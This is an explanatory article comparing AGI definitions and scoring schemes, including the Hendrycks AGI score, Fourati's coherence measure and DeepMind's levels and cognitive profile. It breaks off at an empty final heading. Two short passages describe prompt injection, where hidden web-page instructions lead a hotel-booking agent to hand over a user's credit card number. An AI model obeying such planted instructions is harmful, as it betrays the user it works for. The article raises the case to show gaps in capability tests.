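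Daily News' *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned summary, reports that Marcus later credited Astra with one or two tasks, but does not name them. That would be a reasonable revision given the evidence on novels and proofs, but Marcus has a stake in the count and the panel may disagree with him. In 2025, Brundage forecast "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Such a system would probably be enough for him to win.

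### What eight out of ten adds

A company could train a robot to make coffee in thousands of kitchens and end up with a machine that can do nothing else. Training specifically for eight tasks as different as following a film and writing a legal brief would be much harder, particularly within the bet's cost limits. The bet also allows two failures, so one badly worded task can't decide the result by itself, as it could on the Metaculus lists.

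Three of the ten tasks are to produce a prize-level book, a prize-level screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery. Under the rule, a system that did only the other seven would lose the bet for Brundage, even though few people, if any, could match it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and a reader made much the same point under the original announcement. Marcus and Brundage partly concede this, saying that their criteria came from essays about both AGI and "intelligence on par with leading humans".

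Marcus and Brundage claim only that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so their rule doesn't imply that a system that succeeds on seven falls short of AGI. This limit matters because Marcus has since used the tasks to dispute claims that AGI has arrived. Forrester points out that Marcus also helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. A system could meet that standard without writing a book that deserved a Pulitzer.

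## The AGI score based on human intelligence tests

The definition that Marcus helped write sets a lower bar than prize-level books and Nobel-level discoveries. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The definition came out in October 2025. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence it uses.

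The definition divides human thinking into ten abilities, each worth ten points, and divides each ability into smaller ones with their own tests. A system's points add up to an "AGI score" between 0 and 100 percent, and only 100 percent counts as AGI. The score is a tally of passes on a long list of skills, and its standard is a description of a person rather than a measurement of people. Hendrycks and colleagues did not recruit a group of well-educated adults to take the whole set of tests, so nobody knows what such adults would score.

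Most college graduates would probably score below 100 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus, full marks for finding patterns require a result in the top tenth of the population, and three points are for producing images and short videos. An ordinary history graduate would lose points on all of these. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that 100 percent "represents the human level", but this is the level of an unusually accomplished person.

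### Where the ten abilities come from

The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on a statistical method called *factor analysis*. Suppose 1,000 people each take six tests: vocabulary, reading, general knowledge, mental rotation of shapes, paper folding and mazes. People who do well on vocabulary will tend to do well on reading and general knowledge, and people who are good at rotating shapes will tend to be good at paper folding and mazes. The links between the verbal tests and the spatial ones will be weaker. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain this pattern. Here they would probably find two, which a psychologist might name verbal knowledge and visual processing.

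CHC theory combines more than a century of such analyses and arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as memory or reasoning. The top layer is general intelligence, which is included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do at least somewhat better on all the others. By the 2000s, the publishers of almost every major intelligence test that a psychologist gives one-to-one had moved toward designs based on CHC. Psychologists still argue about parts of the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite some of its critics.

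This gives the score a better answer than the earlier lists have to the question "why these tests?" Nobody has shown that Atari games, model Ferraris and Oscar-caliber screenplays together cover human ability, whereas psychologists spent decades looking for abilities that CHC had missed. The coverage is deliberately limited to thinking, and it doesn't measure whether a system could do paid work, which other definitions use as their standard. (Google DeepMind's cognitive profile also has ten abilities, but a different ten.)

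### How a system earns points

The definition specifies tasks and leaves testers free to choose the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues name public tests where good ones exist, but usually don't consider a high score on them sufficient. They suggest rewording questions, or using similar new ones, to catch a system that has memorized the originals. Anyone can grade a system by hand this way, so two graders may give it different scores.

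The rules for awarding points vary by ability. Science, for example, is worth at most two points. A system earns one point for each subject, among physics, chemistry and biology, in which it would get the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit.

Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, is worth four points. The system takes Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the missing piece of a pattern, once in pictures and once in words. On each version, it earns one point if it scores at or above the human median, or two if it reaches the 90th percentile. For speed, a system earns a point for each of ten simple tasks that it does at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

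Other rules are all or nothing, so a system that just misses a threshold gets the same zero as one with no ability at all. Avoiding *hallucination*, the confident statement of false information, is worth four points. To earn them, a system must hallucinate on less than 5 percent of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with internet search switched off. A system that improved from 40 percent to 6 percent would still get no points. Visual reasoning is worth two points and requires more than 80 percent on each of five tests, which cover tasks such as rotating shapes, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. A system that scored 95 percent on four of them and 79 percent on the clock test would get zero.

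Several of these rules use results from real people, but the people belong to different groups, such as exam candidates, people who took Raven's matrices and people who transcribed recorded speech. The well-educated adult is therefore a composite of these groups.

### From a short story to a score of zero

*Long-term memory storage* is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Its ten points come from nine tests. Four points are for linking things, such as a face with a name or a user with their preferences. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall of things like a phone number, a list or a diagram.

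In the story test, a tester gives the AI a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots. The AI then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In a new session, with external tools switched off, the tester asks about the main events, the characters' motives and the themes. The AI doesn't need to recall the exact wording. If it answers well enough, it earns one of the 100 points in the AGI score, ten of which are for memory storage.

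The test needs a new session because in the old one the story would still be in the model's *context window*, the text that the model can take in at once, and the questions would mainly test reading. To answer the questions in a new session without the story, a model must have stored something from the old one. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the ten points.

It is less clear what "48 hours' worth of experiences" means for software that does nothing between conversations, or how many story questions the AI must get right. Products that save notes about a user and load them into later conversations are harder to grade, because the notes could easily hold a phone number or a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools, such as internet search, but don't say whether a built-in notes feature counts as external. ChatGPT already had one in 2025, so GPT-5's zero presumably depends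 in part on how the testers treated it. Two careful graders could differ by several points on this part of the test.

### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models have overtaken both. GPT-5's total score was 58 percent in the first version of the paper and is 57 percent in the current version.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
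|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
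| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Quick recall, avoiding hallucination | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points, from 27 to 57, in about two years. Twelve of those points (ten in the visual and auditory rows and two in working memory) came from working with images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Because the gains were concentrated in some abilities, the rise from 27 to 57 gives no particular reason to expect the next model to score 87.

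### Workarounds for missing abilities

A system can often use a strength to make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and warn that it can create an illusion of generality. Their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. Because the model retains nothing between sessions, a developer pastes an entire codebase, or weeks of correspondence, into the window each time it starts work. The model might do excellent work this way until there is too much material to process each time.

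Their other example is search, which reduces a model's false statements but hides how unreliable its own recall is. Search also doesn't give the model a growing record of its own experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues think a real memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it learned in training.

A reasonable reply is that people use workarounds too. A doctor who checks a dose in a reference book is not faking medical knowledge, and a manager with a poor memory and a good diary can be a good manager. If a workaround gives the same results, it is hard to see why a definition of AGI should depend on how the system got them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer with a claim about performance, which tests can check. They say the results are not the same, because long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and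 stop working for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra go partly against them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8 percent for about $40,700 in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only its own notes. With the workaround, a harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent for about $18,800. But Astra only had to remember what had happened earlier in the same puzzle environment, while the memory tests require recall two days later in a new session.

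### What has changed since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a newer model. AGI Society found that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct results for GPT-6 Astra. However, other benchmarks give some idea of where a current model would gain points.

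The clearest case is reasoning, where GPT-5 missed one point for adaptation and two for induction. The adaptation point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must work out whether to sort cards by color, shape or number. The player is told only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. To earn the point, a system must make fewer than 15 errors. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as a related challenge, and a model that scores 99.9 percent on it can probably pass the card test. Induction has very likely improved too. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a score of 85 percent for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, on the pattern-finding puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Versions of GPT-5 had scored between about 10 and 18 percent.

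Full marks for reasoning would still add only three points to GPT-5's total. Walsh, an academic quoted in the Australian technology magazine Information Age after Astra's release, similarly argued that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of the ten abilities in the table.

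The evidence on vision is encouraging but indirect. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that poor visual reasoning limited how well AI could operate complex software. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can use a computer through its screen, so that limit is at least weaker now. The Aggregate Digest reports that the leading model scored 88 percent on DynaMath, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams. But three of the six points that GPT-5 missed for vision were for tasks like mentally folding a paper cube or finding a path through a maze, and neither result shows that a model can do those.

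More capable models still hallucinate. GPT-5.5 led several broad rankings in the spring of 2026, yet it was more likely than its main competitors to give wrong answers confidently. One of those competitors might well earn the four points first, even if it scores lower elsewhere.

There is the least evidence about long-term memory storage, although GPT-5 lost the most points there. No developer appears to have published results on the nine tests. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that models struggled to learn from experience on a complex board game, which suggests that the problem remained. Models in products that keep notes can probably pass some of the nine tests, if the notes count. A current model's total is almost certainly above 57, but whether it is 65 or 80 depends largely on memory, and therefore on how graders interpret an ambiguous rule.

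### Adding, multiplying and taking the lowest score

Critics of the score mostly object to combining ten scores into one average. Averaging affects how well a partial score, such as 57 percent, measures how close a system is to AGI. It doesn't affect which systems qualify as AGI, because the average is 100 percent only if all ten scores are 100 percent.

Two other ways to combine the scores are to take the lowest one or to take the *geometric mean*, which for ten abilities means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a system that lacks one ability completely has a geometric mean of zero no matter how good it is at everything else. With GPT-5's scores converted to percentages, the three rules give very different results, and they react differently to better memory:

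| GPT-5's memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, as scored | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, or one memory point | 58 | 49 | 10 |
| 100%, or perfect memory | 67 | 61 | 30 |

Under the average, giving GPT-5 a complete long-term memory would add ten points, as many as its mathematics contributes. That seems too little, since a system that remembers nothing from the day before is hard to use for almost any long job. The geometric mean gives an even stranger result, because the ability to recall one phone number would add 49 points and the rest of long-term memory only 12 more.

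Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would, they say, have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a total that adds up the scores for each part.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities 10 points to favor breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score 51 instead of 57. Doubling that weight changes the score fairly little, so the choice between adding and multiplying matters much more than the exact weights.

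### Fourati's coherence measure

A compromise between these rules comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The argument is that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that an average lets brilliance in one area pay for failure in another. Fourati calls this "compensability", and uses a formula that can allow more or less of it:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

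Here each *s* is a system's score on one ability and *n* is the number of abilities. The formula, called the *generalized mean*, raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. For a system with 100 percent on one ability and 25 percent on another, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 40.

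Fourati does not pick one value of *p*. The coherence measure is the average height of the curve as *p* runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

A system with equal scores on every ability gets the same result at every *p*, so its coherence score equals its average. An uneven system loses points as *p* falls. Fourati worked from the first version of the GPT-5 scores, with its total of 58:

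| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The geometric mean of 16 in the middle of GPT-5's row should strictly be 0, because one of the ten scores is 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 4. The replacement affects the final coherence score much less. With true zeros, GPT-5 would score about 22 instead of 24.

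The range of *p* matters far more. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because lower values make the score depend almost entirely on the weakest ability, while an ordinary average can hide a severe weakness. These reasons are sensible, but they would also support other ranges. For GPT-5, values of *p* below zero add almost nothing to the score, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give about 46, roughly double the headline figure of 24.

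The measure also keeps much of the geometric mean's odd behavior around zero. If GPT-5 had passed one of the one-point memory tests, its ordinary total would have risen by one point and its coherence score would have doubled to about 49. Fourati describes a milder version of this effect as a strength, noting that a hypothetical model with GPT-5's other scores and 30 percent for memory would be much more coherent. But multiplying scores makes sense only when zero means that the ability is absent, and on this scale it often means that the system fell short of a pass mark.

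Fourati also tried multiplying the scores within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score then fell from 70 percent to 19 percent, mainly because of the card-sorting test, which is worth one point out of 100. Its auditory score fell from 60 percent to almost nothing because it failed on speech sounds, rhythm and music, even though it transcribed speech as well as people do. A person who can't follow a beat would also get an auditory score near zero under this method.

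The same difficulty affects whole abilities. A deaf professor of physics would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a score of zero there would make the geometric mean zero. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. Adding up the scores instead would give a more reasonable result, perhaps 85 or 90 percent, but this is still below the threshold of 100. People can be generally intelligent without every ability on the list, so some zeros matter much more than others, and neither rule takes account of this.

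As outside support for GPT-5's score of 24 percent, Fourati points out that it is closer than 58 percent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10 to 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different units. Later results weaken it further. GPT-5.5 reached 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 eight months after GPT-5's release, but there is no sign that its memory, vision and hearing became balanced enough for a comparable score on Fourati's measure.

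Fourati concedes that no single number can capture general intelligence and suggests publishing the ordinary average next to the coherence score. A gap between the two is a useful sign that a system's abilities are uneven. The ten separate scores are more useful because they show which abilities are strong or weak.

### Whether human factors describe machines

A deeper objection is that the ten abilities may be the wrong ones for AI. They come from factor analysis, which describes how people differ from one another, and machines may not differ in the same ways. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

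Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. People's scores on reasoning puzzles predict how well they do on many other mental tasks, but the researchers say this link may not hold for AI. They therefore give reasoning the same ten points as every other ability and do not treat Raven's matrices as a sign of overall intelligence. They use CHC theory as a checklist of abilities worth testing, which doesn't require a machine's mind to have the same structure as a person's. But then the century of human data supports only the checklist, not the equal weights or the idea that the total measures a single thing.

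Some research suggests that AI systems have a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, which found that many capabilities of AI systems improve together as the amount of computing used in training increases. Similarly, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But more computing could improve many separate abilities without there being a general ability behind them, just as more money could improve both a school's orchestra and its football team.

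The same tests may also measure different things in people and machines. Repeating "dog, seven, apple, three, chair" is a memory test for a person, who can no longer see or hear the words. A language model still has them in its context window and only needs to copy them. Even GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in image generation, since an AI computes an image directly but a person often needs tools to make one. They keep image generation as a rough measure of imagination.

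Deriving the list of abilities from a factor analysis of AI systems instead of people would miss some of the most important ones, because factor analysis can only find abilities on which the systems in a sample differ. If every system scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, that ability would not appear in the results. A list based on people would still include it and show the gap, which is probably the best argument for using one.

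The human list has the same gap. Almost every adult can keep pursuing a goal through a day of interruptions and understands that an instruction printed in a letter is not necessarily an order from their boss. People differ so little in these abilities that intelligence tests have had no reason to measure them, so they are not among the ten. AI systems can lack them. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page while booking a hotel may follow them. A system could score 100 percent on all ten abilities and still follow such instructions to hand over its user's credit card number.

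## Google DeepMind's levels and its cognitive profile

Hendrycks and colleagues measure every system against a single standard, the well-educated adult. Two years earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a series of increasingly demanding standards. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI", grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Three of the researchers, including Shane Legg, later helped write the 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, which tries to supply the measurements needed to apply the levels.

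### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, such as the Turing test and OpenAI's definition in terms of valuable work, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how, so an AGI needn't be conscious or resemble a brain. It should consider both the range of tasks and the quality of the results. It should cover mental tasks, including *metacognitive* ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it shouldn't require a body. Demonstrating an ability should be enough, even if laws or safety worries keep the system out of use. The test tasks should resemble things that people value. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

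The resulting grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six rows for performance. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
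| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upward, the framework compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Testers would compare a system's written English, for example, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard stricter, but testers could disagree about who counts as having the skill. In chess, the median club member is much stronger than the median person who knows the rules.

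Morris and colleagues don't always apply the rule strictly. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as expert because it drew better than "most people", which is a much easier standard to meet than drawing better than 90 percent of people who can draw. They add that it may have been only competent in practice, since ordinary users struggled to write prompts that produced its best images. The principle that tests should resemble real use supports this lower rating, although the expert rating is supported by the principle that a demonstration is enough.

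A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, so it may perform far above that level on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were competent at short essays and simple code but still at the emerging level for most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their overall grade was therefore level 1, or "Emerging AGI". A September 2025 version of the paper renames level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but keeps the 2023 grades, so its empty cells do not reflect an assessment of current models.

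The levels can explain some disagreements about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that it had, using a definition that Morris and colleagues place at level 1. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is closer to level 4. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best matches many of the other definitions.

### No list of tasks

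Anyone using the grid to classify a new general system must first decide which tasks count. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and say that unambiguous grades will require a standard benchmark. They don't propose one, because the job is complex and people from many organizations and disciplines should have a say. They would like a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *AGI Defined*, an unsigned summary of the paper, points out that the paper doesn't offer a method for choosing the tasks either.

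The share of tasks that a system must pass is also unsettled. Competent AGI requires at least median performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 150 of a benchmark's 200 tasks would have passed most of them, but few people would call 75 percent a very high share. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

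Showing that a system has *not* reached a level is easier than showing that it has. A tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level requires the system to pass the benchmark, including tasks that testers add later. Morris and colleagues accept that such a system might still fail some test that nobody has tried, but expect any remaining failures to be too unusual to matter in practice. The outcome depends on who adds the tasks, because a company might stop too early and a determined critic could keep adding puzzles indefinitely.

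### Degrees of generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. A program that plays one board game and a self-driving car in a city both count as narrow, yet the car must handle a much wider set of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to know how general a system is because this affects how widely it might disrupt the economy and whether one industry's regulator can oversee it.

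Their own scale has six grades. A system at G.0 has no ability, one at G.1 can do one specific task, and one at G.2 can do a family of closely related tasks. A system at G.3 can work in several areas that need different mental abilities, one at G.4 in most areas of human mental work, and one at G.5 in all of them. They rate AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

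Unlike the grid, the scale separates the Go program from the car. It is less helpful for comparing chatbots, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5 even though it could control a web browser and carry out longer plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record such differences on three other scales, for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals. Like the grid, the scale also lacks a list of the areas of human mental work, which would be needed to decide whether a system has moved from G.3 to G.4.

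### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues address that gap by listing mental abilities instead of tasks. There are too many human tasks to list, but if most of them draw on the same few abilities, testers can measure those abilities. The 2026 framework has ten, which they call *faculties*. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are *composite*, meaning they need several basic faculties to work together.

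| Faculty | What it covers | Something testers might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Following the events in a video |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Speaking with suitable emotion |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
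| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the store |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some facts |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behavior toward a goal | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Overcoming obstacles | Predicting how objects will move |
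| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding people and responding suitably | Working out what someone else believes |

The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, so unlike the CHC list, it doesn't depend on abilities that vary a lot between healthy people. Executive functions include keeping a goal in mind, and metacognition includes judging where a piece of information came from. An AI agent needs similar abilities to book a hotel without obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Testers would still have to write tasks that check whether an agent can do this.

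Some of the categories overlap. Burnell and colleagues put working memory under executive functions because it also involves attention and sometimes reasoning. They acknowledge that learning and memory are hard to test separately, although the two can fail in different ways. A system might never take in a colleague's new phone number, which is a failure of learning, or it might know the number on Monday and lose it by Friday, which is a failure of memory. A single weakness could also lower several scores. For example, a system that could not keep track of intermediate results would probably do badly at executive functions, reasoning and problem solving.

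Machines also have abilities that people lack. A language model receives text directly, whereas a person has to see it, hear it or feel it as braille. Burnell and colleagues include direct text input under perception and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. This would allow for a case like the deaf physics professor, whose auditory score is a poor measure of general intelligence, but they don't specify which senses a system can do without.

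Google DeepMind presents the ten faculties as a hypothesis. There are good reasons to expect, for instance, that a system with poor planning will struggle with long projects, but Google DeepMind says researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance in real work.

### From answers to percentiles

The testing procedure has three stages. In the first, testers would write a varied set of private, independently checked tasks to measure an ability such as attention. Some should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others hard for both.

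Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers would calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties, such as attention, and report the ten percentiles as a cognitive profile.

A percentile in this sample can mean something very different from the same percentile in the 2023 grid, which compares a system with skilled adults. Suppose 5 percent of the adults in the sample can program, and a system writes code better than 96 percent of the whole sample. It outperforms the 95 percent who can't program but only one in five of those who can. The result would look outstanding in the cognitive profile, but in the grid it would be at the 20th percentile, below the competent level.

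Before testers can calculate a percentile, they have to combine the results of many tasks into one score for each faculty. They could simply average the results, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that *item response theory* might be more reliable. This is a statistical method, common in educational testing, that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker at the same time. One standard version uses this formula:

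$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. If *a* is 1, the chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88 percent when it is two units above.

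The method gives more weight to questions that better distinguish strong test takers from weak ones, and it allows fair comparisons between those who got different questions. But the simple version assumes that all test takers find roughly the same questions hard. A model might solve an olympiad problem and then miscount the chairs in a photograph, and a single number for its ability would predict neither result well. Testers would have to check how well the formula fits AI systems before relying on it.

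### Above the median or near the top

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't call either of the last two kinds AGI, and they want further scrutiny even of the third, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

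Three invented systems show how much the pattern matters:

| System | Learning | Each of the other nine faculties | Average percentile | Above the median on all ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 99 | 91 | No |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| C | 99 | 99 | 99 | Yes |

On its first day in a job, System A would reason, plan and read other people better than almost anyone in the sample, but after a month it might still be making mistakes that its manager had corrected in the first week. System B would be unremarkable at everything but might be easier to trust with a long job. A's average percentile is far above B's and close to C's. Burnell and colleagues don't propose an overall average, so a reader of the profile would see A's weakness immediately.

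The median standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in 1,000 would be. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, the figure would be only about 9 percent, assuming that scores follow the usual bell curve. By this standard the great majority of people have "significant cognitive weaknesses", though most of them hold down jobs and run households. A score just below the median is a much smaller weakness than having almost no ability to learn.

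A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties could still beat far fewer than half of the people in the sample at all ten. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system can match the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at social cognition.

At the 99th percentile this problem nearly disappears. At most 1 percent of the sample can beat the system on any one faculty, so at most 10 percent can beat it on at least one of the ten. Someone who thinks of AGI as "about as capable as an ordinary person" might choose the median, while someone worried about AI replacing nearly all mental work would have more reason to choose the 99th percentile.

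### How certain a profile can be

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poor, for instance because the instructions are unclear or the questions are too similar. They may measure something other than the intended faculty, or may have appeared in the system's training data. The system may also give different answers when it repeats a task. A profile should therefore show a range for each faculty as well as a single percentile.

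These ranges matter most when someone wants a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a system is a little above the median on all ten faculties, and each measurement has a 90 percent chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, all ten measurements will come out above the median only about 35 percent of the time, so a tester would usually report at least one weakness that the system doesn't have.

Thresholds at the highest percentiles depend on very few people. In a sample of 1,000, only ten score above the 99th percentile, so a few unusually talented volunteers could move the threshold. Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter standard, which would require a system to beat the best score in the sample on every faculty. That score is even less stable because it could depend on whether one gifted person signed up.

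### Tools, speed and character

The profile describes a whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model alone is hard to isolate and isn't what people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of connected modules, which nobody tests one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

Tools can still spoil a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its search skills rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues propose deciding case by case which tools to allow. The people in the sample should get the same tools, so a system with a search engine would be compared with people who also have one.

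Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately for tasks across all ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of their ten abilities. How fast a system solves a problem depends partly on its thinking, such as whether it picks a good strategy, but also on its computer chips and network connection. The same model could become twice as fast because its owner bought better hardware, and it would be odd to say that its mind had changed. Speed can still matter a great deal, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and an assistant that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

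They also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. They treat willingness to take risks and agreement with human values as tendencies rather than faculties, though both help determine whether a system is safe to use. Deception is listed as a social skill, with a note that it could be harmful. If testers included it, a system that was better at misleading people would score higher for social cognition. Morris and colleagues had also leaned toward testing dangerous abilities, since most of them have good uses too, but warned that a public test could help malicious developers train for them.

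A strong profile wouldn't show that a system is ready for a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who plans to use a system in a hospital, for example, must also test it on the hospital's own work. If the system fails that test, the profile might help explain why.

### What researchers have built since

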